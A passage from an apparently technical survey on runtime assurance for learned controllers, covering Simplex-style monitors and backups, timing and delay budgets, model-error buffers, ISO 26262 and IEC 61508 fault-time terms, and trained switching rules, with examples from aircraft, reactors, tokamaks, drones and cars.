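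Every participant needed a longer stick than the theory requires. Kovacs and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in judging the stick's angle and speed and in applying the force. In their model, a controller that must tolerate a 10% error in its response to the angle needs a stick more than twice as long as a perfect controller does. The participants were beginners, so an engineered backup would probably do better. However, a backup whose delay is close to √2/λ can tolerate almost no error.

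### Unstable aircraft and an unstable reactor

Stein applies the same reasoning to the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its designers wanted a slight instability at supersonic speed, because this makes an aircraft more efficient and agile. At subsonic speed the instability became much stronger, with a growth rate of up to 6 per second. Stein compares flying the X-29 by hand to balancing a one-foot stick, which a pilot could not do for long.

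The control hardware had to be fast compared with this growth rate. Stein measures its speed by the available bandwidth, the frequency up to which the whole loop responds as the design assumes. The actuators worked up to about 70 radians per second and the sensors up to 120. But the fuselage began to bend at about 40, and the computers, which sampled 80 times a second, had a similar limit. The available bandwidth was therefore about 40 radians per second.

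A result by Hendrik Bode shows what this costs. Feedback reduces the effect of disturbances at some frequencies and amplifies it at others. If S(ω) is the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance at frequency ω, then for a system with one unstable growth rate λ

∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = πλ.

The total is positive, so amplification outweighs reduction, and the excess is larger in a more unstable system. If a controller spreads the amplification evenly over the available bandwidth Ω, it amplifies disturbances by a factor of e^(πλ/Ω), or 1.6 for the X-29. Because the aircraft also had to suppress slow disturbances well, the lowest factor any controller could achieve with that hardware was about 1.75. Several teams failed to find a design that met the usual military stability margins, and the X-29 flew with a special exemption. It completed 374 flights without incident, but Stein recommends,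 as a rule of thumb, that later aircraft have an available bandwidth of at least ten times the growth rate λ.

A prototype of the Saab Gripen, which was about half as unstable as the X-29, crashed while landing in 1989. Large commands required its control surfaces to move faster than they could. In Stein's simulations of a similar controller for the X-29, the aircraft responded normally to small commands, but once the surfaces were moving at full speed, a slightly larger command made it diverge. Saab redesigned the Gripen's control software but lost another aircraft to a similar problem in 1993. Its second redesign of the software was successful.

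The Chernobyl reactor had a lower growth rate, which Stein estimates from the final rise in power at 1.5 to 2 per second. At that rate, an uncorrected deviation would double in 0.35 to 0.46 seconds. In his simplified account, the automatic controller drove in all three available banks of control rods at full speed when the power began to rise, but the rods had too little effect and moved too slowly. Operators had earlier disabled circuits that would have shut the reactor down automatically. Stein argues that these circuits would have acted in time.

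The growth rate also depends on operating conditions. The reactor was stable at full power and unstable at low power, and the X-29 was much more unstable at subsonic speeds than at supersonic speeds. A threshold that works in one condition may trigger intervention too late in another, and measurements of the deviation alone may not reveal the change.

### Plasma in a tokamak

A tokamak is a fusion research machine that holds a ring of hot plasma with magnetic fields. Stretching the plasma vertically improves its performance but makes it unstable, so that any movement up or down grows exponentially. If the controller loses control of the plasma, the discharge ends with large heat loads and electromagnetic forces on the wall. *On the feasibility of model-based feedback control of vertical instability growth rate* (2026) points out that a plasma can be in the correct position while the instability's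 growth rate has become dangerously large. A monitor that measures only position would miss this, so the paper proposes controlling the growth rate as well.

*Implications of Vertical Stability Control on the SPARC Tokamak* (Nelson, Garnier and colleagues, 2024) simulates the problem for a machine then under construction. The machine's thick metal wall slows the instability to a growth rate mostly below 100 per second, so a deviation usually takes about 7 milliseconds or more to double. The control loop has a 0.2-millisecond filter and another 0.3 milliseconds of delay. In the simple model above, the two together would reduce the recoverable set by only 5% if the previous controller applied no force, or by 10% if it pushed the wrong way.

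The magnets, however, take longer to respond than the loop. The voltage on the control coils reached its limit within 2 milliseconds, but the current, which produces the force, could take almost 10 milliseconds to peak. With these limits, the largest displacement from which the plasma recovered was about 3.5 centimetres, or 6 to 7% of the plasma's minor radius. The team expected disturbances of up to 5%.

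They then tested many plasma shapes with a displacement of 5%, and counted a plasma as caught only if it returned to the centre without coming within a centimetre of the wall. The weakest coil current they tried, 15,000 amperes, lost several of the most unstable shapes, while 20,000 amperes caught them all. Raising the voltage compensated for delay. With the 0.2-millisecond filter, 300 volts caught every plasma, while a 1-millisecond filter required about 450 volts.

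A measure that slows the instability can also slow the correction. Steel plates near the plasma reduced the growth rate from 91 to 73 per second, but they also partly shielded the plasma from the control coils. Without the plates, the plasma moved slightly further after a disturbance but returned to the centre slightly sooner, and the designers left the plates out.

Several groups have tried learned controllers on tokamaks. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) introduced a controller that learns to command all the magnetic coils. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) applies the approach to a tokamak in the United States.

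Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, tested a learned controller on a machine where vertical instability is a frequent problem. In one series of 251 discharges, 95 ended in a disruption, and loss of vertical control caused 77% of those. The team trained a neural network in simulation to reduce the plasma's distance from the centre, then used it to control the real plasma in more than ten discharges. In the seven they analysed in detail, the average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres, similar to the usual controller's, and the network used less control effort.

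The network controlled the plasma only during a window fixed in advance, such as from 550 to 750 milliseconds into one discharge, and the usual controller ran the rest of the time. The experiment is good evidence that a network can stabilise a real plasma. But because the handover followed a schedule, it provides little evidence about whether the usual controller could have regained control of a plasma that the network was failing to stabilise.

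The time scales of these systems differ by more than a factor of ten:

| System | Time scale | Learned controllers | Source for the time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIII-D plasma | Instabilities can grow within milliseconds | Trained for magnetic control | *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* |
| EXL-50U plasma | In simulation, a command every 0.1 ms and a measurement delay of 1 ms | Controlled the real plasma's vertical position | Xing and colleagues |
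| SPARC plasma (simulated) | Deviation doubles in about 7 ms or more | Tried on other tokamaks | Nelson and colleagues |
| Uniform 1-metre stick | Deviation doubles in 0.18 s | Tried on a Furuta pendulum | Calculated from the model of Kovacs and colleagues |

### Dead time

In some systems, a correction has no effect for a while after the actuator carries it out. For example, a person who turns a shower tap has to wait for the water already in the pipe to run out. Engineers call this delay dead time. A faster computer cannot shorten it, because it is a property of the controlled system.

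Suppose a quantity is falling by 2 units a minute towards a floor of 70, and a correction takes 30 minutes to work. The quantity will fall another 60 units before the correction has any effect, so the backup must start by the time it reaches 130. That is still far above the floor, and nothing looks wrong without a forecast.

The threshold depends on the rate of fall. At half a unit a minute, it would be 85. A small error in the estimated rate matters because its effect grows throughout the dead time. If the true rate is 2.5 units a minute, a correction that starts at 130 takes effect at 55. If the quantity is steady at 100 and then starts to fall by 2 units a minute, it will reach the floor in 15 minutes, before any new correction can work. The designers then need a faster second actuator, or they must keep the quantity higher from the start.

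If the learned controller causes the fall, its command may have the same dead time as the correction. A monitor that checks each command as it goes out could then immediately send the opposite command, and the two would nearly cancel. This fails if the actuator works in only one direction. For example, an injected drug can't be withdrawn, so the monitor would have to check the dose before the injection.

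Dead time can also make a backup overcorrect. If it sends a full correction every five minutes while the quantity is falling, it will have sent six before the first takes effect. To avoid this, its forecast has to include the corrections it has sent that haven't yet taken effect. A controller called a Smith predictor does this with a model of the system. Xing and colleagues report that a Smith predictor let the EAST tokamak control plasmas with higher growth rates than it otherwise could.

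If a system has dead time but no instability, the designer can compensate by acting earlier, provided the forecast is good enough. Instability removes that freedom because every deviation grows by a factor of e^(λτ) during the delay, where λ is the unstable growth rate and τ is the dead time. This holds whether the delay comes from computation or flow through a pipe.

### Systems without a resting state

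Once a car has stopped, its backup controller has little left to do. An aircraft in flight has no such resting state, so its backup has to keep flying, for example in a loiter circle. In a level turn, the radius of the circle is v²/(g tan φ), where φ is the bank angle. At 60 m/s and a bank of 30 degrees, the radius is about 640 metres. The space needed grows with the square of the speed, as a car's braking distance does, and the monitor must also allow time for the aircraft to roll into the turn.

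If a spacecraft's backup controller steers it to a safe orbit, the time available to override the learned controller ends when the spacecraft can no longer reach that orbit with its remaining thrust and fuel.

A walking robot can come to rest safely only when it is standing. If the backup controller cuts the power in the middle of a step, the robot may fall like an inverted pendulum. If its mass were concentrated one metre above the ground, a deviation from balance would grow at a rate of about 3.1 per second, doubling in 0.22 seconds. A better backup would finish the step by placing the foot where it can support the robot's weight, then keep the robot standing still.

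Shutting down can also take a system through more dangerous states. The Chernobyl reactor had to pass through its unstable range whenever operators started or stopped it. Nelson and colleagues found that the instability in SPARC's plasma grows at rates above 100 per second in some of the shapes the plasma might take during shutdown, because it is then further from the wall that slows the instability. In both cases, a backup that responds to danger by shutting down has to control a less stable system than the one it took over.

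A system's ability to reach a safe state can depend on the phase of operation. Stein's example is the Airbus A320, an airliner that is stable without its computers. If the electronic controls fail in cruise, the aircraft can keep flying and the crew can land it with a simple mechanical system, but a complete failure just before an automatic landing could be catastrophic.

A backup that must keep working also needs to be more reliable than one that only has to stop the machine. Stein puts the failure rate of the best electronic equipment at between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand per hour. Designers therefore install several copies and take a majority vote of their outputs, and they need 2f + 1 copies to tolerate f failures. Voting doesn't help if all the copies contain the same design error, so the X-29 had three digital channels and three analogue backups with much simpler control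 laws.

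## Delay, sampling and model error

A monitor works from old measurements and an imperfect model, and the backup takes time to act. Designers therefore add a buffer so that the monitor triggers before the last moment when the backup could still work. To size the buffer, they add up the delays in the loop and then allow for errors in the measurements and the model.

### The time budget

The reaction delay has several parts. These are hypothetical worst-case values for a car:

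| Stage | Delay | Distance travelled at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 0.05 s | 1 m |
| State estimation | 0.05 s | 1 m |
| Wait until the next check | 0.10 s | 2 m |
| Computation | 0.05 s | 1 m |
| Switching | 0.05 s | 1 m |
| Brake response | 0.20 s | 4 m |
| **Total** | **0.50 s** | **10 m** |

A sensor needs time to take a reading and send it. Estimation adds more lag because the computer usually averages several readings to reduce noise. If it averages five speed readings taken 25 milliseconds apart, they are on average 50 milliseconds older than the latest one, so averaging adds 50 milliseconds of lag when the speed is changing steadily. Averaging more readings gives a smoother estimate but a longer lag.

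The monitor checks only at intervals, so it may not detect a threshold crossing immediately. With ten checks a second, a car that crosses the threshold just after a check can travel for almost 0.1 seconds before the next one. The average wait is half the interval, but a worst-case budget must include the full interval and the longest computing time rather than the average.

A good design can remove most of the switching time. In *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017), the backup computes its command first in every cycle and places it in the actuator's buffer. The learned controller runs next, and the monitor replaces the backup's command only if it approves the learned one. If the monitor runs out of time, the backup's command is still in the buffer.

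Brakes build up force gradually. If the force rises steadily to its full value over 0.4 seconds, the car stops within a few centimetres of where it would if the brakes had done nothing for 0.2 seconds and then applied full force.

Prediction can compensate for some of the delay. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues, 2018) describes a monitor that uses the last measured state and the command already in force to compute every state the system could be in when the next command reaches the actuators. The monitor then tests the proposed command from all of those states. For a car at a steady 20 m/s, a distance reading of 60 metres that is 0.1 seconds old means 58 metres now. The buffer then only has to cover the possible error in this prediction.

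### Looking ahead to the next effective chance

If the monitor lets the learned controller continue, it can't intervene until the next check, and that intervention takes effect only after the remaining delays. The monitor must therefore intervene now if the system could reach a state outside the recoverable set before then. This extends the usual one-step check to cover the delays. With the delays in the table, the monitor has to predict the system's possible states up to half a second after its latest sensor reading.

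The size of the buffer depends on what information the monitor has about the coming commands. For the car travelling at 20 m/s with brakes that can slow it at 8 m/s², a half-second delay adds 10 metres to the stopping distance if the speed stays constant and 14.3 metres if the car accelerates at 3 m/s² during the delay. A monitor that has only this acceleration limit to work from needs the larger buffer. If it also receives the learned controller's command, and that command is to brake at 4 m/s², 4.8 metres are enough. Checking the actual command therefore gives the learned controller more freedom than assuming the worst case.

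*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* avoids computing the reachable states by shrinking the recoverable set by a margin. Its monitor uses a function h that is positive inside the recoverable set, and switches to the backup if h is below its maximum rate of decrease multiplied by the time step. When two robots might collide, the calculation assumes both take the worst possible action, since they can't tell each other their plans.

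For the car, h is the distance left over after a full stop, d − v²/(2b). If the car accelerates at a rate a, h falls at v(1 + a/b), which is 27.5 metres per second at 20 m/s with a = 3 m/s². Over half a second, this gives a threshold of 13.75 metres, about half a metre less than the 14.3 metres the car needs, because the rule uses the rate at the current speed and the car gains speed during the step. Over a step of 0.1 seconds, the error is only 2 centimetres. Using the highest rate the car could reach within the half second gives 14.8 metres, which is safe and slightly cautious.

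The same threshold helps prevent rapid switching. The monitor returns control only when h exceeds m times the threshold, where m is greater than one, so it should not have to intervene again for at least m steps.

### How often the monitor must check

In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues use a theorem prover to prove the safety of three supervised unmanned aircraft. They treat the learned controller as a black box with limited speed and assume that the monitor checks at least once every τ seconds. In these models the backup acts as soon as the monitor switches, so τ covers only the wait between checks, and a designer would have to allow for other delays separately.

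In one example, a drone follows another and must keep a minimum distance. Both fly at speeds between V_min and V_max, and the backup brakes the follower at a rate A. The proof works only if

τ ≤ (V_max − V_min)/A,

which is the time the backup needs to brake from the highest speed to the lowest. The team discovered this requirement while constructing the proof. For speeds between 5 and 20 m/s and braking at 5 m/s², the limit is 3 seconds, which is easy for most sensors to meet.

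Another drone meets an intruder head-on and has to move sideways by a distance D. With sideways acceleration A, this takes √(2D/A) seconds, and τ must be shorter than that. The monitor must switch while the two are still more than

D + 2V_max(τ + √(2D/A))

apart. If D is 50 metres, A is 4 m/s² and V_max is 20 m/s, the sidestep takes 5 seconds and the switching distance is 250 metres plus 40 metres for each second between checks. Checking every 2 seconds satisfies the limit on τ, but it forces the monitor to intervene at 330 metres instead of the 254 metres needed with ten checks a second.

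The third aircraft has fixed wings and must stay inside a circular airspace. Its learned controller may fly in an inner circle, and outside that circle the backup turns the aircraft back towards the centre. The ring between the two circles must be at least as wide as the distance the aircraft can fly in τ seconds plus twice its largest turning radius. For an aircraft limited to 15 m/s along each axis and turning at 0.2 radians per second, with one check a second, the ring must be at least 21 + 212 = 233 metres wide. Checking ten times as often would narrow the ring by 19 metres, while doubling the turn rate would narrow it by 106.

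### Rebooting as a delay

Some designs recover from software crashes by restarting the whole computer. If the backup runs on that computer, it can't issue a new command until the restart is complete, so the restart time becomes part of the delay.

Jagtap and colleagues run the learned controller, monitor and backup on a single processor. A watchdog timer, a hardware clock that the software must reset every cycle, restarts the computer if the monitor or backup fails to finish. The actuators hold their last command until the restart is complete. With a control cycle of 50 milliseconds and a restart time of 250 milliseconds, every command must be safe to hold for 300 milliseconds. The monitor checks that the backup could handle the system's state both after 50 milliseconds, in case nothing fails, and after 300 milliseconds, in case the computer restarts. The system must also respect the safety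 constraints throughout.

The processor originally took seconds to boot. Changes to the startup software cut this to under 250 milliseconds, and faults were then injected while the processor controlled a simulated pendulum and a laboratory helicopter. The pendulum's deviations grow exponentially at a rate of about 1 per second, so an uncorrected deviation grows by 35% in 300 milliseconds but more than sevenfold during a two-second reboot. A longer restart shrinks the set of states the backup can handle, and for some systems it leaves none. Separate hardware for the backup removes this limit but costs more.

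The reboot also destroys unfinished work. Abdi and colleagues give an example of three tasks that need 1, 2 and 4 units of processor time and recur every 3, 8 and 22 units. Normally the slowest task finishes within 12 units. If a restart forces all three to begin again at the worst moment, their formula gives the slowest task a finishing time of 29 units, past its deadline of 22, even if the reboot itself takes no time. In their simulations with tasks that could interrupt one another, every set of tasks that used less than half the processor's capacity could tolerate a restart.

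*Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017) sets restart times to protect a system from attackers. After each reboot, the backup stays in control while the computer looks for a safe time for the next restart. The restart must come soon enough that even an attacker's worst commands couldn't cause a violation before it is complete, and that the backup can recover the system afterwards.

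### Brakes weaker than the model

A monitor can have no delay at all and still act too late because its model is wrong. Suppose it assumes braking of 8 m/s², but a wet road reduces the real figure to 5 m/s². A car at 20 m/s then needs 40 metres to stop instead of 25. If the backup starts braking at 25 metres, the impact speed is

√(20² − 2 × 5 × 25) = 12.2 m/s.

To avoid the impact, the backup must start 15 metres earlier, or 0.75 seconds earlier at that speed.

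The required buffer grows with speed. At 40 m/s the car needs 60 extra metres, or 1.5 seconds, while at 5 m/s it needs less than a metre, or 0.19 seconds. In this example, weak brakes add 60% to the stopping distance at any speed, whereas a delay adds a fixed time to the buffer and an error in the distance reading adds a fixed distance. A margin in seconds that is right at 20 m/s would therefore be too small at 40 m/s and larger than needed at 5 m/s.

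Gentle braking doesn't show how much grip the tyres have, so the error may go undetected until an emergency. If the designer always assumes a deceleration of 5 m/s², the highest safe speed at 25 metres from a wall falls from 20 to 15.8 m/s, even on a dry road.

### How far ahead a monitor can predict and see

Small model errors grow over a long forecast. An error of 1 m/s² in the predicted acceleration shifts the predicted position by 12.5 centimetres after half a second, 2 metres after two seconds and 12.5 metres after five. In an unstable system, the error grows exponentially.

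The movement of other people adds more uncertainty. After half a second, a pedestrian who can walk at 1.5 m/s in any direction could be anywhere within 0.75 metres of their starting position. After four seconds, that radius is 6 metres. A monitor that had to avoid every possible position four seconds ahead would stop the car for people just walking along the pavement.

Frequent checks shorten part of the forecast. The monitor has to predict the learned controller's behaviour only until its next effective chance to intervene, and by then it has a new measurement. But it must also predict the backup's whole manoeuvre, and a stop from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² takes four seconds. A backup that reaches a safe state sooner therefore makes the forecast more reliable.

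A monitor also can't respond to an obstacle its sensors haven't detected. Smaili and Berkane (2025) point out in *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* that standard barrier-function filters assume the system knows its safety function everywhere. Their filter leaves the main controller's command unchanged while obstacles are out of range, then gradually activates the safety constraint as one comes closer. They prove that the system stays safe, but the proof assumes each command immediately affects how fast the system approaches the boundary. That assumption suits a robot whose velocity the controller can set directly, but in a car the command changes the acceleration, and the speed takes time to follow.

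For the car, the sensor range r must cover both the delay and the stopping distance. With a delay of τ and braking of b, the highest safe speed is

v = −bτ + √(b²τ² + 2br).

With τ = 0.5 seconds and b = 5 m/s², a range of 60 metres allows a speed of up to 22.1 m/s. If fog reduces the range to 20 metres, the limit falls to 11.9 m/s, even if the road is empty, because the monitor can't detect whether the road is clear beyond that range. These limits assume stationary obstacles. Two such cars approaching each other head-on need twice the range, since both must stop.

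### Worst-case and probabilistic buffers

A worst-case buffer assumes that every error takes its most harmful value at the same time. For the car at a measured speed of 20 m/s, the allowances add up as follows:

| Allowance added | Distance at which the backup must be triggered |
|---|---|
| None, with braking of 8 m/s² | 25.0 m |
| Delay of 0.5 s at constant speed | 35.0 m |
| Braking of only 5 m/s² | 50.0 m |
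| Acceleration of 3 m/s² during the delay | 56.6 m |
| True speed 0.5 m/s higher and true distance 1 m shorter than measured | 60.0 m |

The full buffer is 35 metres, longer than the original stopping distance. In return, the car stops in time whenever the errors stay within the assumed limits, no matter how often the monitor intervenes.

A probabilistic buffer is smaller because several independent errors are unlikely to be extreme together. Suppose four independent errors each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 metre. Adding three standard deviations for each error gives a buffer of 12 metres. But the total error has a standard deviation of 2 metres, so a buffer of 6 metres covers three standard deviations of the total. The error would exceed this buffer about once in 740 interventions.

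Whether a buffer's failure rate per intervention is acceptable depends on how often the monitor intervenes. If the buffer fails once in 1,000 interventions and the monitor intervenes once in 1,000 hours, there is one failure per million hours, a thousand times the commercial aviation figure of one per billion hours. If retraining the learned controller makes interventions ten times as frequent, failures with the same buffer also become ten times as frequent.

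Assuming independence is also risky, because snow can make the road slippery and the lidar unreliable at the same time, and a wet road weakens braking at every stop that day. For very rare failures, the calculation also depends on the extreme ends of the error distribution, where there is little data. In the example above, 12 metres would give a failure rate of about one in a billion, but only if the normal distribution holds six standard deviations from the mean.

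Worst-case limits have a similar weakness. A car's top speed has a physical limit, but wind and tyre grip have no clear worst value, so the designer has to choose one, and the guarantee fails if conditions are worse. It therefore makes sense to use firm limits where physics or hardware provides them, and to state the probability of exceeding the others.

### The same budget in industrial standards

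Engineers in other industries use similar time budgets. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines the fault tolerant time interval as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event (Jones, Gangadhar et al., 2024, *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*). The vehicle's safety mechanisms must detect the fault and respond within that time.

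ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) describes the standard as an adaptation of IEC 61508, a more general standard for electronic safety systems. The corresponding term there is process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, from an association of industrial equipment users, defines it as the time between a failure and the hazardous event if the safety function does not act. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* matches the terms in the two standards:

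| Part of the budget | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|
| From failure to harm if nothing intervenes | Fault tolerant time interval | Process safety time |
| Detecting the fault | Fault detection time interval | Diagnostic test interval |
| Detecting the fault and reaching a safe state | Fault handling time interval | Safety response time |

In both standards, the time in the last row must be shorter than the time in the first. This is the same comparison between delay and time available, but the measurement ends at a different point. The definition of the safe state matters as much as the measured delays. Suppose a fault makes a car hold 20 m/s when it is 60 metres from a wall, which it will hit in 3 seconds. Braking at 8 m/s² stops the car in 2.5 seconds, so if the safe state means standing still, the rule leaves half a second for detection and other delays. The car actually has 1.75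 seconds, because braking postpones the collision. But if the designer counts the car as safe once the brakes are on, the rule appears to allow the full 3 seconds, and a car that takes that long to start braking will crash.

Deciding when a hazardous event begins can also be difficult. Jones and colleagues say current practice relies on subjective judgement. They propose injecting faults in tests and simulations and measuring the time until a hazard score from 0 to 100 crosses a threshold. The shortest time for each hazard becomes its fault tolerant time interval. This makes the measurement repeatable, although people still have to choose the threshold. Engineers must then divide the interval among the parts of the system, and *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that ISO 26262 gives very little guidance on this.

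A learned controller can also issue a dangerous command without any component having failed, so there may be no clear moment to start timing. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, avoids a similar problem in industrial plants by starting when the process reaches the trip point, the threshold at which the safety function activates. This is closer to how a run time assurance monitor works.

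Dearden's budget adds the response times of the sensor, the logic unit and the final element, such as a valve. The total must be less than the process safety time minus any delay caused by an inaccurate trip setting. A common rule of thumb limits the response time to half the process safety time. Dearden considers this somewhat arbitrary because it ignores how the equipment ages. The rule leaves room for the response time to grow by about 7% a year, compounded, over ten years. That may be reasonable for a valve that collects deposits but is far more than an electrical switch is likely to need.

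Suppose the process safety time is 20 seconds and the trip setting can add 1 second, leaving 19. A new system with a 1-second sensor, half a second of logic and an 8-second valve responds in 9.5 seconds. If these times grow by 2%, 0.5% and 7% a year, the total reaches 17.9 seconds after ten years and exceeds the 19-second limit after eleven. Dearden handles random failures separately, by limiting the probability that the safety function fails when needed. To catch gradual slowing, he recommends measuring response times during routine tests and correcting any that prematurely exceed their predicted end-of-life values.

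## Switching to a backup controller

In the Simplex architecture, either the learned controller or the backup has full control of the machine, and the monitor decides which. The monitor needs one rule for switching to the backup and another for switching back. If it switches to the backup too late, the backup takes over in a state from which it can't recover, and if it switches back too soon, control can jump between the two controllers several times a second.

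### One full cycle

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents a programming framework for robots, with rules for both switches. The programmer supplies a main controller, a backup, a checking interval and two regions of the state space, and the compiler generates the monitor. The team tested it on a drone that patrols a small city. The main controller was the flight software of PX4, an open-source autopilot. It isn't a learned controller, but the monitor treats it as a black box, as it would a neural network.

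In normal operation, the main controller flies the drone. In the paper's example program, it issues a command every 10 milliseconds, while the monitor checks the state every 150 milliseconds. The monitor doesn't examine the commands in between, so each check has to allow for any command the actuators accept.

At each check, the monitor computes every state the drone could reach within two intervals, or 0.3 seconds. If any of these states is outside the safe region, the monitor switches to the backup. Looking ahead one interval would not be enough. Suppose the drone could hit a wall in 0.2 seconds. A monitor that looked ahead 0.15 seconds would keep the main controller running, and at the next check only 0.05 seconds would remain. The backup runs every 0.06 seconds, so the drone might hit the wall before the backup issued its first command. With a two-interval look-ahead, the monitor switches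 at least one full interval before the drone could leave the safe region.

The backup then takes over and steers the drone away from danger. Desai and colleagues prove that the drone never leaves the safe region if that region is a recoverable set, meaning that the backup can keep the drone inside from every state in it. They used all the space outside the obstacles as the drone's safe region. This includes states in which the drone is moving too fast to stop before hitting an obstacle, so the proof applies only if the map leaves enough room around each obstacle.

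The monitor returns control to the main controller when the drone reaches a smaller, safer region, from which no command could take it out of the safe region within two intervals. The main controller then keeps control for at least one interval. The backup must be able to bring the drone to the smaller region from every safe state in a finite time, or the main controller might never regain control.

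On a course through four points, the drone took an average of 10 seconds with the main controller alone, 14 seconds under supervision, and 24 seconds with the backup alone. Without supervision, the main controller could collide with obstacles. In 104 hours of simulated flight, the main controller was in control more than 96% of the time, and the backup took over and prevented a potential failure 109 times.

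The drone also crashed 34 times. Each time, the monitor had switched to the backup, but the operating system didn't run it in time. If the two counts don't overlap, as the paper's wording suggests, nearly a quarter of the takeovers failed. The proof assumes that the backup runs on schedule. Desai and colleagues believe a real-time operating system would prevent these crashes, but they had not yet tried one.

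### Why a forecast without a crash is not enough

As with the car two seconds from a wall, a monitor that switches only when its forecast contains a crash can act too late. Miller and colleagues reproduce this failure in a system with only three states. They then change one transition to show that switching at the edge of the recoverable set can waste freedom. The table shows where each controller takes the system in one step:

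| Current state | Backup | Learned controller, first example | Learned controller, second example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Start | Middle | Middle |
| Middle | Crash | Crash | Start |

In the first example, a monitor that looks one step ahead predicts that the learned controller will move from the start to the middle. The monitor allows the move because no harm occurs in the middle, but from there both controllers lead to a crash. As before, a monitor with a longer forecast would fail in the same way if the path to the crash were longer too.

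A monitor that checks the recoverable set avoids this. The backup can keep the system at the start forever but crashes from the middle, so the set contains only the start. The monitor therefore rejects the learned controller's first move, and the backup keeps the system at the start.

In the second example, the learned controller would return from the middle to the start, so the system could alternate between the two states forever under the learned controller. But the backup still crashes from the middle, so the recoverable set is the same as before. The monitor rejects every move the learned controller proposes, and utilization is 0% when it could safely be 100%.

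The monitor can use this extra freedom only by relying on the learned controller, because the backup can't help once the system is in the middle state. Safety then depends on the learned controller doing what it did before. If retraining changes its behaviour there, the system crashes. With this backup, a guarantee that holds for any learned controller therefore requires part of the waste. A backup that could also bring the system back from the middle state would remove the waste.

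### Training the switching rule

Miller and colleagues use reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, to find a switching rule that gives the learned controller more time in control. In the basic version, the rule receives a reward of 1 for each step in which the learned controller is in charge and a large penalty if the system enters an unsafe state. Later rewards count for less, because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay.

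They work out how large the penalty must be. If the system has n states and the largest reward for one step is r, the penalty is

r / (γⁿ(1 − γ)).

A run can earn at most r/(1 − γ) in rewards. If a rule depends only on the current state and ever enters an unsafe state, it does so in fewer than n steps, because a run that stayed safe for longer would revisit a state and then repeat the same loop forever. The discount therefore multiplies the penalty by more than γⁿ, which leaves it larger than all the rewards together. An unsafe rule thus has a negative total, while a safe one has a total of at least zero. Whenever a safe rule exists, the rule with the highest total is therefore safe, and no other safe rule earns more.

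This theorem covers an optimal rule on a finite model, not the rule a neural network has learned when training stops, which may be neither optimal nor safe. The formula is also impractical for large models. With a discount factor of 0.995, a model with a million states would need a penalty more than 2,000 digits long. In their experiments, Miller and colleagues replaced n with the maximum number of steps in a training run, which gives a penalty of about 424 for 150 steps.

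Each network was tested after each of 20 rounds of training, and the best-performing version among those that were safe in the tests was chosen. In one scenario, training produced a safe rule only after the network's width was doubled. The evidence that the trained rules are safe therefore comes from simulation.

In each scenario, one or more vehicles follow a leader and must not get too close. The team compared the trained rule with two look-ahead methods. One simulates where the untrusted controller would take the vehicle. The other computes a set that contains every state the vehicle could reach, allowing for errors in the estimate of its current state. Each cell gives utilization and the minimum time to collision (negative after a violation):

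| Scenario | Simulation look-ahead | Reachability look-ahead | Trained rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, variation 1 | 69.8%, 335 ms | 12.1%, 123 ms | 54.3%, 680 ms |
| Cruise control, variation 2 | 65.8%, −82 ms | 14.8%, −19,000 ms | 64.9%, 617 ms |
| Cruise control, variation 3 | 67.1%, −576 ms | 18.8%, 617 ms | 72.2%, 630 ms |
| Steered vehicle, variation 1 | 69%, 122 ms | 35.6%, 153 ms | 53.3%, 86 ms |
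| Steered vehicle with an obstacle, variation 1 | 51.6%, 47 ms | 77.9%, 32 ms | 52.8%, 194 ms |
| Aircraft among buildings, variation 1 | 66.2%, 373 ms | 64.6%, 506 ms | 89.0%, 639 ms |
| Four followers | Not reported | 53.8%, 1 ms | 46.7%, 212 ms |

The team trained the rule on variation 1 of each scenario and changed the follower's starting position and speed in the other variations. In the second cruise-control variation, the trained rule had almost the same utilization as simulation look-ahead and avoided the violation that occurred with look-ahead. It did best with the aircraft, where it had the highest utilization and the largest margin.

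The trained rule did worse in several other cases. In the first cruise-control variation, simulation look-ahead was also safe, and its utilization was 15 percentage points higher. In all three variations with the steered vehicle, simulation look-ahead had 65% to 69% utilization, compared with 48% to 53% for the trained rule, and kept a slightly larger margin. When the team added an obstacle, reachability look-ahead had 76% to 78% utilization, compared with 49% to 54% for the trained rule, although the trained rule kept a larger margin. Miller and colleagues conclude that training had produced a safe rule there but not an optimal one.

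The violations in the cruise-control scenario are hard to interpret. Miller and colleagues attribute them to the flaw in their first three-state example, which arises when a monitor checks only for harm. But they report that both look-ahead methods used a recoverable set in this scenario, which should have prevented violations if the follower started inside the set. The changed starting conditions may have put the follower outside it. In the other scenarios, the look-ahead methods checked only for harm, and none of the reported runs violated the limit.

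The trained rule also had no violations in 100 randomised runs of each scenario, and reachability look-ahead had none either. With 95% confidence, 100 runs without a violation show only that the violation rate is below about 3% per run. The trained rule has a clearer advantage in speed, taking 6 milliseconds per decision with four followers, while reachability look-ahead took 876.

The method doesn't work for every kind of requirement. Suppose a delivery robot must visit a depot at least once and earns rewards only elsewhere. The designer can always increase the robot's rewards by choosing a rule that postpones the visit a little longer, so no optimal rule exists.

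### Checking more states while the system runs

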